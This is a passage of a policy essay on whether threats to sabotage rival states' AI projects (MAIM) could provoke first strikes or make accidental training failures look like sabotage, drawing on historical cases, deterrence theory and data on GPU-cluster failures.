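Like Iraq after Osirak, Iran was reacting to bombs and not only to threats. It was also much weaker than its attackers. China and the United States could deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, so they might have less need to hide their AI projects.

Iran's program was also subject to inspection by the IAEA, which had a detailed inventory of Iran's uranium, a legal right to check it and a board that could complain. When Iran excluded inspectors, everyone could tell how much visibility they had lost. No comparable agency inspects AI projects, so a threatened government could tell its laboratories to publish less, and foreigners might take months to notice.

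Uranium can sit in a sealed tunnel for years and still be useful, but a data center needs constant power and cooling. When American bombers attacked the underground enrichment plant at Fordow in 2025, they aimed at its ventilation shafts. A buried data center would probably need far more cooling than an enrichment plant, and its vents and power lines would be obvious targets.

Software is easier to hide than uranium, because a finished model is a set of files that engineers can copy to other sites without any shipment that a satellite could detect. A threatened AI power would therefore probably hide its progress long before it could move its data centers underground. Inspectors knew how much uranium Iran had had but lost track of where it was, whereas a state threatening an AI program would more likely know where the data centers were but not how close they were to producing something dangerous.

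AI companies have a reason to stay visible that Iran lacked, since they earn money by releasing models and need to convince customers the models are good. But a government could let them keep selling older models while their best ones remained unreleased.

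## Could the threat provoke a first strike?

A threatened state that cannot hide its data centers and doubts that compliance would protect them may attack first. It could hit the threatener's own AI project, the hackers and missiles that would carry out the sabotage, or something unrelated to AI that the threatener values.

### What the target could hit

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists the possible targets in an AI project, including laboratories, chip factories, data centers, power plants, the models themselves, and the people involved, from researchers to investors. Wrecking the threatener's project would not stop the sabotage, but it would keep the threatener from pulling ahead while the threatened state rebuilt. In Mueller's chess analogy, a state that is losing the race might gladly trade its rook for its opponent's queen. A threatened state that is winning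 the race would be giving up the queen, so it has more reason to attack the means of sabotage.

A first strike would only have to delay the threatened attack. A three-week delay might be enough for a state that expects to reach superintelligence within the month, but it would do little for one that is years away. Useful targets would be hard to find, though. China and the United States each have more missiles than the other could destroy in one strike, and malicious code meant for a data center may already be inside it.

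The target can remove sabotage code from its own network without attacking anyone. But if the threatener notices it is losing access, it has to use the code soon or give up the option. Removing the code could therefore trigger the sabotage that the target's engineers are trying to prevent.

Retaliation against something unrelated would normally come after the sabotage, so it would not be a first strike. If the sabotage was covert, though, the two governments would disagree about who started the fight. The target would believe it was retaliating, while the threatener's public, unaware of the sabotage, would see an unprovoked attack. The target might even have the better legal case, because most sabotage of an unfinished AI project would be preventive, and Mueller notes that preemptive war may be legal but merely preventive war usually isn't.

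### Reciprocal fear

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling imagined a man who hears a noise at night, takes his gun downstairs and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the man may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar may be about to shoot only because he has guessed that the man thinks this. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

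A sabotage threat could provoke a first strike if the target thinks an attack is likely enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the target loses nothing if neither side attacks, 4 if it strikes first, and 10 if it waits and the threatener strikes first. If *p* is the chance that the threatener will strike, the target's expected loss from waiting is 10 × *p*. Striking first means a loss of 4 whatever the threatener was planning, so the target does better to strike first when *p* is above 40%.

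Before the threat, the target puts the chance of an attack at 20%. Waiting has an expected loss of 2, so it waits. The threat raises its estimate to 45% and the expected loss from waiting to 4.5, so it strikes. The target is no greedier than before and would still prefer that nobody attack.

Now suppose the threatener faces the same losses. It planned to strike only if the target's project crossed a line, but it knows the threat has frightened the target and doesn't know how much. If it thinks there is an even chance that the target's estimate has passed 40%, it must put the probability of an attack at 50% or more. Its expected loss from waiting is then at least 5, so it should strike at once, even though the target's project hasn't crossed any line. If the target can follow this reasoning, it will see that its estimate of 45% was too low.

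The same reasoning can also calm both sides. If the threatener thought there was only a 25% chance that the target's estimate had passed 40%, it would wait, and a target that knew this could lower its estimate again. Both sides rank the outcomes as in Jervis's Stag Hunt, where everyone prefers cooperation and only distrust prevents it. Near the threshold, a small change in what each side believes about the other can decide whether they go to war, so a false alarm would be enough to start one.

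Unlike the man on the stairs, the target can stop its project, which brings the 45% back down if the target trusts the threatener's assurance. The illustration therefore applies mainly to a target that expects an attack whether or not it complies.

### Japan in 1941

Japan is the best-known case of a state that attacked because of another's pressure. In July 1941 it moved troops into southern Indochina, within reach of British Malaya and the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. The United States responded by freezing Japanese assets, and American officials let the freeze become an almost complete embargo on oil. Japan had been buying about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, and its reserves would last less than two years in a war.

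The pressure gave Japanese leaders a deadline, although many officials in Washington had expected it to restrain Japan. Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of the Naval General Staff, compared his country to a patient who would certainly decline without an operation but might recover with a dangerous one. Japan's fleet was about 70% as strong as the American fleet in late 1941, but new American ships under construction would reduce that to about 30% by 1944. In September 1941, Japan's leaders decided to prepare for war in case negotiations failed, and in December they attacked.

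A government that builds up its means of sabotage close to a frightened rival risks prompting the rival to attack them first. Japan bombed Pearl Harbor so that the American fleet could not interfere when it seized the oil in Southeast Asia. The United States had kept that fleet in Hawaii since 1940 partly to deter Japan, and it was sending heavy bombers to the Philippines for the same reason. Japanese aircraft destroyed about half of those bombers within hours of Pearl Harbor.

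Mueller cites Japan as a state that launched a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and he thinks Chinese leaders could plausibly feel similar desperation if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI. Japan's case shows that a state may attack a much stronger one without expecting to defeat it outright.

But it is not a case of reciprocal fear, because Japan's leaders did not think the United States was about to attack them. In the illustration, a state loses nothing by waiting if no attack comes. Japan stood to lose a lot by waiting whether or not it was attacked, and more each month. If a state in the illustration expected to lose more than 4 by waiting in peace, it should strike first even if it were certain that nobody would attack it. Japan could also have complied, but it would have had to give up its conquests in China, and Jervis thought it would rather risk defeat. A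 state with smaller ambitions might have complied.

A sabotage threat does not drain a target's strength as the oil embargo drained Japan's. A closer parallel would be a China that falls further behind each month because of chip controls and then learns that any attempt to catch up will bring sabotage. Even then, China could keep using the chips it already had, whereas Japan used up its oil. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would correspond to the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to escalate into war. Captured chip factories would be much less useful than captured oil wells, though, because they depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers.

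### The danger from the leader

The fullest study of when AI might lead to preventive war is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025). It examines three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms. According to a passage quoted in Import AI, the risk is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last.

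Their framework has four variables. Burdette and Demelash did not design it for sabotage threats, but it suggests how such a threat might affect a target that is thinking about attacking first:

| Variable in the RAND study | How a sabotage threat could change the target's view |
|---|---|
| **The expected shift in power** | If the threatener keeps working on its own AI, the target expects to fall behind, perhaps permanently. |
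| **How well preventive action would work** | Little changes, unless the threatener also disperses or hardens its project. |
| **What preventive action would cost** | The cost rises, because the threatener has prepared the means to hit back. |
| **Whether conflict looks inevitable** | Conflict looks much more likely, so the target has less peace to lose by attacking. |

The first and last effects make an attack more attractive, while the third makes it less attractive. A threatener could weaken the first effect by limiting its own project, but it can't avoid the last, because a threat of sabotage works only if the target believes conflict is a real possibility.

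Burdette and Demelash also found that states were more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps this conclusion. It poses a difficulty for MAIM, which concentrates on the state that is behind and wants to sabotage the leader. If the RAND researchers are right, the leader may be more dangerous, particularly after it builds AGI. A government that had just built AGI while a rival threatened to wreck it would have a reason to destroy the rival's project, both to keep its monopoly and to end the threat.

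In this account, leaders' beliefs matter so much that anyone who advises governments faces a dilemma. In *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark (2025) asks whether it is better to tell policymakers how powerful AI may become or to say little and hope that things stay calm. Telling them may make preventive attacks more likely, but saying little leaves governments unprepared. MAIM's proponents have to tell them, because the threat makes sense only to people who think superintelligence could settle the balance of power.

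RAND's policy exercises suggest the same. *Infinite Potential* describes participants discussing what the United States should do if China might reach AGI first. They considered options that could undermine stability in a crisis more or less seriously depending on how large and lasting they thought a first-mover advantage would be. They also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether such an advantage would last. A quick judgment that it would not last would help prevent a panicked attack, but a judgment that it would last could hasten one.

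### Less time to reconsider

Miles Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the usual reasons for expecting nuclear powers to avoid preventive wars are weaker for AI. The superpowers had decades to work out the idea of mutual destruction, start military talks and agree on confidence-building measures. AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, so leaders might believe a point of no return was very close. If they thought a rival was about to neutralize their nuclear deterrent, Brundage writes, the pressure to strike first could become overwhelming "even with incomplete information." He calls this preemptive war, though the usual term is preventive.

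He also worries about a "flash war," in which automated systems respond to each other faster than people can intervene. The name comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. In Schelling's example, the two men could still put down their guns if they had a moment to talk. Two governments that let software decide how to respond to a cyberattack might not have time to talk, and Brundage expects hotlines to be too slow unless governments prepare them for this purpose in advance. A threatener might even see automation as an advantage, since Mueller calls taking humans out of the decision the ultimate way to make a threat of retaliation credible.

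Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr likewise warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race brings three dangers: losing the race, causing a war and losing control of the technology. They write that even unjustified fears of a disarming attack could make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis." They add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had sabotaged its systems, so both sides could expect to win. Covert sabotage, which MAIM's proponents prefer to open attacks, would make that mistake more likely.

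Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is in nobody's interest, partly because it makes catastrophes more likely, by which they mean events about as bad as the deaths of 100 million people. They list preventive war as one of five catastrophic risks from AI and think it is particularly plausible if the leading state cannot credibly commit to not dominating the others. A threatener that exempts its own project has the same problem, since the target must wonder what the threatener will do once it has no rival.

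These are mostly arguments about what could happen. They identify pressures that would push governments toward attacking but cannot show how strong those pressures would be compared with the fear of nuclear war.

### Nuclear weapons and scattered targets

James Fearon thinks fear of nuclear war will remain strong. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the bigger and stronger side usually wins. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If AGI does not change this, a state that comes second in the race can still protect its vital interests, so it does not need to start a war to avoid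 coming second.

Fearon answers the obvious objections. If a rival used AGI to build a perfect missile defense, for example, a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the rival's territory or hide them on the seabed. That might preserve deterrence in theory, but a government that found a foreign nuclear bomb in one of its ports would have good reason to fear a surprise attack.

Fearon sees less danger in a planned nuclear first strike than in "reciprocal fears in an intense crisis or nascent war," which is Schelling's mechanism. Cyberattacks might reduce that danger slightly, because a government that suspects hackers in its own military networks can't be confident that any complicated operation will work.

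Changing the losses in the invented illustration shows how far Fearon's argument applies. Suppose that striking first brings a 5% risk of a nuclear war, and that such a war would mean a loss of 1,000. This adds 50 to the expected loss from striking first.

| | Cost of striking first | Cost if the threatener strikes first | Strike if the chance of an attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original illustration** | 4 | 10 | 40% |
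| **A first strike leaves the threatener with most of its means of sabotage** | 8 | 10 | 80% |
| **Striking first risks nuclear war** | 54 | 10 | Never |
| **Striking first risks nuclear war, but the target thinks losing its project would end its independence** | 54 | 100 | 54% |

The third row reflects Fearon's view, in which even a state that is certain of an attack does better to wait for it. In the last row, leaders still think a nuclear war would be ten times as bad as losing their project, but they consider that loss so great that a 5% risk of such a war can be worth taking. The threshold then falls to 54%. Fearon would say that these leaders are mistaken about what AGI can do, but they would act on their own beliefs. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a government might do so again to keep a rival from gaining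 a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

Rendall and colleagues also give reasons for doubt. They find it hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power to stop what looks like harmless activity, and they say many officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The second reason is weaker than it was, and they themselves quote President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

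Nuclear weapons give less protection against small attacks. Mueller is sure that some sabotage would be too subtle, limited or ambiguous to risk a nuclear response, although neither side knows in advance where that threshold is. A first strike would therefore more likely resemble the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder than Pearl Harbor. Mueller warns that a small conflict can grow into a large one, but also notes that wars between states are rare and that leaders don't usually take large risks knowingly when they go to war.

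Attacks that are small enough to be safe may also accomplish little. Mueller says that crippling the American AI industry by physical force would require more than "a few low-casualty pinpricks," because it is large and diverse. A target that damaged one data center would anger the threatener without stopping its project. But the threatener faces the same difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues base MAIM on the claim that AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. If they are right, a frightened target can also do serious damage by striking first. The target has less to gain from a first strike if sabotage is harder than they claim, but then the original threat was also weaker than it looked.

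### Is the race to blame?

Hendrycks and Khoja reply in AI Frontiers that building superintelligence gives states a reason to fight in any case, and that the resulting tensions are "not confined to MAIM." Much of the case that a first strike is a danger supports them, because Brundage, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, and Rendall and colleagues all warn about unrestrained competition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum even suggest that "carefully crafted deterrence measures" might be safer than racing.

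In the illustration, the target already put the chance of an attack at 20% because of the race, and the threat raised that estimate to 45%. The reply explains only the 20%. Without a threat, the estimate might still have climbed past 40% as the two projects approached superintelligence, and a threat that persuaded both countries to slow down might have prevented that. But the threat frightens the target immediately, while any calming effect comes only after both sides have slowed down and seen each other do it. A target whose estimate passes 40% in the first week may strike before then.

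An announced threat has a clear advantage over a surprise attack because it gives the target a chance to comply. If a government would sabotage its rival's project anyway, saying so beforehand makes the rival's fear more accurate and may save both from a fight. But accurate fear can still lead the rival to strike first if it doesn't know what it must do to be safe.

Brundage makes a similar distinction. He accepts that a coalition of states might have to threaten force against a country whose AI posed a clear and imminent danger, and he admits that this can look much like the preemptive war he fears. But he thinks the two differ because the coalition would be enforcing well-defined safety and security standards that the country had broken, whereas the pressure to strike first comes partly from the lack of such standards. As of December 2026, the United States and China have not agreed on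 any such standards.

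## What if an accidental training failure is blamed on sabotage?

A government that expects sabotage may see it where there was none. Training runs for large AI models often break down without sabotage. If an important run fails soon after a rival has threatened to disable it, the target's leaders will have to decide whether it was an accident or an attack, perhaps before their engineers know what went wrong. Mistaking an accident for sabotage could start the cycle of reciprocal fear that Schelling described.

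### How training runs fail on their own

During training, thousands of chips each process part of the data and then pool their results to adjust the model slightly, repeating this for weeks or months. Usually every chip has to work at every step, so one broken chip or cable stops the whole run until engineers work around it and reload the last saved copy of the model.

Faults that are rare in a single part become routine in a large cluster. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that connects a cluster's chips, repeats an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 chips whose network links each last five years on average. At that rate, one of the 100,000 links fails roughly every 26 minutes.

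The best-known older figures come from Meta's 2024 account of training its largest Llama 3 model. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Hardware caused 78% of them, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Meta still kept the run working more than 90% of the time.

Hardware was responsible for the same share in a newer Meta job on about 32,000 chips. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, sorted its 678 interruptions by cause:

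| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-speed memory on the chips | 155 | 22.9% |
| Devices attached to the servers | 122 | 18.0% |
| Timeouts in communication between chips | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty calculation by a chip | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Unknown | 7 | 1.0% |
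| Everything else, including maintenance and reboots | 162 | 23.9% |

For a cluster of 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues put the rate at one failure every 18 minutes. Each restart took about 10 minutes, so the cluster would have done useful work only 44% of the time. They raised this to 80% by letting the rest of the cluster keep working while the affected part restarted.

Silent data corruption is a wrong calculation that the hardware does not report. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports that the corruption can look like harmless numerical noise, make the model's errors jump, or stall its progress. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites a Google estimate of one such event every week or two during Gemini training. It also notes that some chips pass factory tests and go wrong only under the heavy load of training.

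These errors are hard to trace. In one case at Meta, 32 neighboring numbers, out of two trillion in the model, suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The engineers found the faulty machine by working out which server held those numbers. They traced all 37 interruptions in the table's numerical category to seven servers, but the investigations took from several hours to several days.

Software faults also cause failures, and their symptoms overlap with those of bad hardware. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines 62 crashes in which a program tried to access memory it wasn't allowed to use. It traces 41 to code written by ByteDance's own programmers and 21 to the machines or the systems underneath. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, also changes its code while a model is training, so when a run fails just after an update,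 its engineers can't easily tell whether the update or a machine is to blame.

Engineers often don't try to find the exact cause of a training failure. An idle cluster is expensive, so ByteDance's system may remove a whole group of suspect machines and resume training without identifying the faulty one. Sometimes nothing is visibly broken. *Leto* (2026) reports that in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, engineers resolved 22.7% of failures by restarting on the same hardware. In a study of a 256-chip cluster, such restarts resolved 73% of failures.

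Training can also become unstable when all the hardware is working. When Google trained its PaLM model, announced in 2022, the model's measured error spiked on about 20 occasions. Engineers solved the problem by going back to a copy saved shortly before each spike and skipping some of the data. The skipped data caused no spike when they fed it to the model at a different point in training, so the data alone didn't cause the spikes.

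Most of these failures would alarm nobody, because software deals with them within minutes and government ministers never hear of them. Meta's engineers explained all but seven of 678. When they deliberately caused about 1,500 failures to test their diagnostic software, it identified the right server 97.8% of the time. But that test covered only jobs that froze, and identifying the server that failed does not explain why it failed. The cases most likely to raise suspicion are slow, silent errors and a finished model that is worse than expected.

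### Seeing a plan in an accident

Hendrycks and colleagues write that chance affects how a training run turns out, so developers struggle to foresee the result even when the code has no errors, which gives cover to many cyberattacks. The same unpredictability can also lead a developer's government to mistake an accident for sabotage.

Jervis gave a reason to expect governments to make this mistake. He argued in 1968 that leaders see other states' behavior as more centralized, disciplined and coordinated than it is. They know that confusion and disobedience shape their own government's policies, but they see only the results of a rival's policies and look for a plan behind them. If an event harms them, they tend to assume that somebody intended it. In the late 1880s, American and German agents in Samoa provoked each other without orders from home, and each government mistook the other side's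 provocations for official policy.

A hacker acting without permission could cause the same confusion today. An accident is a more extreme case, because the target would be looking for a plan behind something nobody did. Jervis also thought that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because hostile acts are dramatic and cooperative ones often look like inaction. A threatener that leaves a data center alone for a year gets no credit for it, because the target sees its own failures but not the threatener's restraint.

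Whether an accidental failure is blamed on sabotage depends largely on who investigates. Engineers who restart a cluster several times a day first suspect bad memory chips, while security officials may be quicker to suspect sabotage. Jervis cited an experiment in which advanced police trainees saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. Warnings can also shape what people expect to see. In late November 1941, Washington told General Walter Short in Hawaii to expect "hostile action" at any moment. Short took this to mean sabotage and prepared for it, but ten days later Japan attacked from the air. A public threat to sabotage AI projects would probably bring security officials into investigations that companies now leave to engineers.

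Sabotage is also a convenient excuse. A laboratory director who has spent billions on a disappointing model would rather blame a foreign enemy than a bad design. Soviet prosecutors used the same excuse in 1928, when they tried more than fifty engineers and managers from the coal mines around Shakhty for "wrecking" and blamed accidents and shortfalls on a conspiracy with foreign backers.

### The same evidence after a threat

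A government that reasons correctly can also reach different conclusions from the same failure, depending on what it believed beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run fails in a way that is three times as likely under sabotage as by accident. Before any threat, officials put the chance of sabotage at 1%. The failure triples the odds from 1:99 to 3:99, so their suspicion rises to about 3%, and they will probably blame the equipment. After a rival has declared that it will disable dangerous projects, they start at 20%. The same failure then raises the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, and their suspicion rises to 43%.

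Further failures of the same kind widen the gap:

| Failures so far | No threat | Declared threat |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1% | 20% |
| **One** | 3% | 43% |
| **Two** | 8% | 69% |
| **Three** | 21% | 87% |

The lower rows are correct only if the failures are independent, and often they aren't. Meta's 37 numerical failures in one job came from seven bad servers, though that many failures might look like a sabotage campaign. Officials who count every failure separately will be far too confident that they are seeing sabotage.

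A foreign hacker found on the network after a training failure may have been there only to spy, as Buchanan showed, but investigators will be tempted to treat the discovery as proof of sabotage. Suppose they would find a foreign hacker 90% of the time after sabotage and 60% of the time after an accident. If they initially thought sabotage was 20% likely, the discovery should raise that estimate only to 27%.

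### Errors in both directions

Investigators in Illinois made this kind of mistake in 2011. After a pump failed at a small water utility near Springfield, somebody found a login from Russia in the computer logs from five months earlier. A state intelligence center reported that hackers had burned out the pump, and the press said it might be the first foreign cyberattack on an American utility. The login belonged to Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system and was on vacation in Russia when the utility asked him for help. Nobody at the intelligence center had called him. Federal investigators found no evidence of an attack.

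In other cases the cause is harder to establish. Undersea cables fail 150 to 200 times a year worldwide, mostly because of anchors and fishing gear. In November 2024 two data cables in the Baltic Sea failed within about a day of each other, and Germany's defense minister, Boris Pistorius, said that nobody believed it was an accident. Suspicion fell on a Chinese ship, the *Yi Peng 3*, that had dragged its anchor across the area. Swedish accident investigators could not determine whether the crew had dropped the anchor deliberately. In January 2025, after a cable to Latvia was damaged, Sweden seized another ship, the *Vezhen*, on suspicion of sabotage. Swedish prosecutors released it about a week later and blamed bad weather and poor equipment and seamanship.

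Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity on April 28, 2025. The next day a Spanish judge opened an inquiry into possible computer sabotage, although the grid operator said it had found no sign of an intrusion. In June the Spanish government reported that excess voltage had spread because the grid failed to control it. The government found no evidence of a cyberattack, but it took about seven weeks to rule one out.

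As Jervis described, people tend to see a string of unrelated events as one plan. Within a week in November 2026, failures hit Microsoft's email, several American banks, Apple and a classified network at the National Security Agency, and a fault at the aviation regulator grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. Associated Press' *Rubio says 'zero' information that US outages are linked* (2026) lists causes such as a router upgrade and a software bug. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" of a hostile actor. But Laura Loomer, a prominent supporter of President Trump, called the failures "very clearly a coordinated cyber attack" without offering any evidence.

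But real attacks were under way as well. *MAGA questions Trump administration after wave of tech outages* (Matthews, 2026) reports a confirmed cyberattack on Optimizely, whose software runs on many large websites. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that hackers had also breached an unclassified CIA system. Neither attack appears to have caused the outages. But precautions against attack caused at least one of them. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that the security agency's network had failed to come back up properly after staff patched newly discovered flaws. An AI laboratory that rushed to protect itself against a sabotage threat might likewise have more accidents, starting just after the threat.

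*The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he was "98 percent" certain that the outages were not a cyberattack. He might have been less certain if China had threatened such attacks the month before. Suppose his suspicion started at 5% and the evidence lowered it to 2%. If a threat had raised his initial suspicion to 50%, the same evidence would have lowered it only to 28%, and few officials would tell the public not to worry about a 28% chance of a foreign attack.

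Iran made the opposite error with Stuxnet. The worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly created, was damaging centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant well before a security company in Belarus discovered it in June 2010. Iranian engineers had blamed bad parts and their own mistakes, which was a sensible guess because the centrifuges were an old design that often broke on their own. An American who took part in the operation told the journalist David Sanger that it was partly meant to make the Iranians doubt their own competence.

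Stuxnet also shows why a government can't simply assume that a training failure was accidental. A state that has been fooled before, or that knows what happened to Iran, knows that an enemy may want it to accept an innocent explanation.

The false alarms in Illinois, the Baltic and Spain did not lead to retaliation, which is somewhat reassuring. But investigators had time, and no leaders in these cases thought they would lose their independence by waiting. The record also contains only the mistakes that somebody later discovered, so nobody can tell from these cases which error is more common.

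### Does it matter who did it?

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that MAIM lacks the clear attribution of nuclear deterrence, in which the victim of an attack would usually know who launched it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution," because the risk of sabotage can be a deterrent whether or not the victim can identify the saboteur.

Accidental failures may partly serve the purpose of sabotage, because repeated failures can discourage a government whether a saboteur or a bad memory chip causes them.

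But if the cause of a failure doesn't matter, anonymous sabotage only adds to the failures that laboratories already deal with. They have responded to those failures with better engineering. Meta, for example, redesigned its system to raise useful work from 44% to 80%, and it kept building large models despite 678 interruptions.

Sabotage can change a target's behavior only if the target believes that the sabotage depends on that behavior. As Jervis wrote in 1982, a policy has the desired effect on its target only if the target perceives it in the way that was intended. Accidents can weaken this belief because they continue whatever the target does. Suppose a government halts its fully autonomous AI research in return for a promise that its other projects won't be sabotaged, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the threatener is cheating. One of the permitted projects then fails in a way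 that is three times as likely if the threatener is cheating, which raises the government's estimate to 25%. The government may conclude that it gains nothing by complying, even though the threatener has kept its word.

Attribution matters even more if the target wants to retaliate. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), the game theorists Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky modeled a defender who faces several possible attackers. Each attacker privately knows how much it would gain from an attack and attacks if the gain outweighs the retaliation it expects. The defender wants to punish only the guilty party but sees just an imperfect signal. The signal may identify the right attacker or the wrong one, fail to detect an attack, or indicate one when there was none.

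In this model, one state's aggressiveness encourages others to attack, because the defender suspects that state more and everyone else less. Suppose China knows that either the United States or Russia sabotaged a training run. If both were equally likely to do it, each has a 50% chance of being guilty. If an American threat makes the United States four times as likely a culprit as Russia, the probability of American guilt rises to 80% and that of Russian guilt falls to 20%. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves expect countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, to want to disrupt their rivals' development. An American threat would make this safer for Russia by shifting China's suspicion to the United States.

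Better information about attacks doesn't always strengthen deterrence in the model. Reducing false alarms does, because the defender can act on an alarm with more confidence. Detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the attackers are hard to identify, because the extra cases may leave the defender less sure whom to punish. Insisting on too much certainty can also weaken it, because attackers know that a defender that would have retaliated on fairly good evidence may now hold back when final proof doesn't arrive.

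The model concerns retaliation against attackers, whereas MAIM uses the attack itself as the deterrent. The model therefore can't refute the claim that sabotage deters without attribution, but it applies to whether anyone would dare to carry out the sabotage. It also assumes that the defender correctly judges each suspect's likely behavior, which Jervis gives reason to doubt. If the defender exaggerates how often others attack, it will punish innocent states for accidents.

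Better diagnosis of training failures has mixed effects on MAIM. A target that can recognize its own accidents is less likely to retaliate over one, but it is also more likely to recognize real sabotage, which makes covert attacks riskier for the states expected to carry them out. MAIM's proponents could reasonably accept this trade, since they want sabotage to serve as a message, but attackers would lose some of the cover that proponents count as an advantage.

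If the target wrongly accuses a threatener of sabotage, the threatener will find it hard to prove its innocence. Its denial will carry little weight, even over a hotline, because it would also deny the charge if it were guilty. Sometimes it may have good evidence because its spies were watching the data center when the training run failed, but to show that evidence, it would have to admit that it had been inside the target's network.

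## Can such a threat be made to look defensive?

Other states are unlikely to believe a government that denies sabotaging a training run, and they are hardly more likely to believe one that says it made a threat only out of fear. A state that wanted to dominate its rivals would say the same. To be believed, the government has to do something that such a state would refuse to do.

Andrew Kydd, whose work on the spiral model explained how suspicion grows, also studied how states can reduce it. In his theory of costly reassurance, set out in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), a gesture reveals a state's motives only if it requires giving up more than a greedy state would accept, but no more than a security-seeking state would. If both kinds of state would make the gesture, an observer learns nothing from it.

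Kydd applied the theory to the end of the Cold War. In 1987 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846, with each side inspecting the other. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government that planned to invade Western Europe would have needed those divisions.

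Even so, Brent Scowcroft, the American national security adviser, suggested in January 1989 that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western alliance. Many doubts lasted until Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall later that year. A threatener that expects superintelligence within months may not have time for such a long series of gestures.

### How much a signal has to cost

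Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning the race to superintelligence is worth 100 to a dominance-seeker and 20 to a security-seeker, and that gaining the target's trust is worth 30 to either. A threatener that halts its own project gives up its chance of winning. If that chance was 60%, a dominance-seeker loses 60 by halting and a security-seeker loses 12, so only the security-seeker would halt in exchange for trust worth 30.

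| What the threatener does | Cost to a dominance-seeker | Cost to a security-seeker | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Halts verifiably with a 60% chance of winning** | 60 | 12 | Only a security-seeker |
| **Halts verifiably with a 20% chance of winning** | 20 | 4 | Both |
| **Delays briefly, cutting its chance from 60% to 55%** | 5 | 1 | Both |
| **Promises to halt, but nobody can check** | 0 | 12 | Both |
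| **Halts verifiably with a 60% chance of winning, but fears that the target will cheat** | 90 | 42 | Neither |

In the fourth row, the dominance-seeker loses nothing because it makes the promise and secretly carries on. In the last row, the threatener sees a 30% chance that the target will keep working and dominate it. That would be a loss of 100, so either expected loss rises by 30. A state with good intentions may then be too frightened to make the one gesture that would prove them.

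The second row implies that an offer to accept limits is weak evidence of a state's motives if that state is behind, because it gives up little. If American officials are right that their country leads, an American limit would reassure China more than a Chinese limit would reassure the United States. But the leader also has the most to lose by accepting a limit.

The earlier Bayesian example, in which a threatener earned trust by limiting its own project, assumed that only 10% of dominance-seekers would accept such a limit. If nobody could check the limit, nearly all of them might accept it, so accepting it would earn little trust.

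### MAIM's stabilizing measures

MAIM's proponents argue that deterrence needs maintenance. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their missile defenses so that both would stay vulnerable to retaliation. They propose several measures to stabilize MAIM in the same way:

| Measure | Purpose | Would a dominance-seeking threatener refuse it? |
|---|---|---|
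| **Clarify the escalation ladder** | Keep governments from misreading an act of sabotage | No |
| **Build data centers in remote places** | Keep cities out of the crossfire | No |
| **Stop chip smuggling** | Keep large AI projects away from rogue regimes and extremists | No |
| **Agree not to fortify data centers** | Keep every project open to sabotage | Possibly, if its own project leads |
| **Inspect AI projects** | Separate dangerous projects from ordinary services | Yes, if inspectors visit its own project too |
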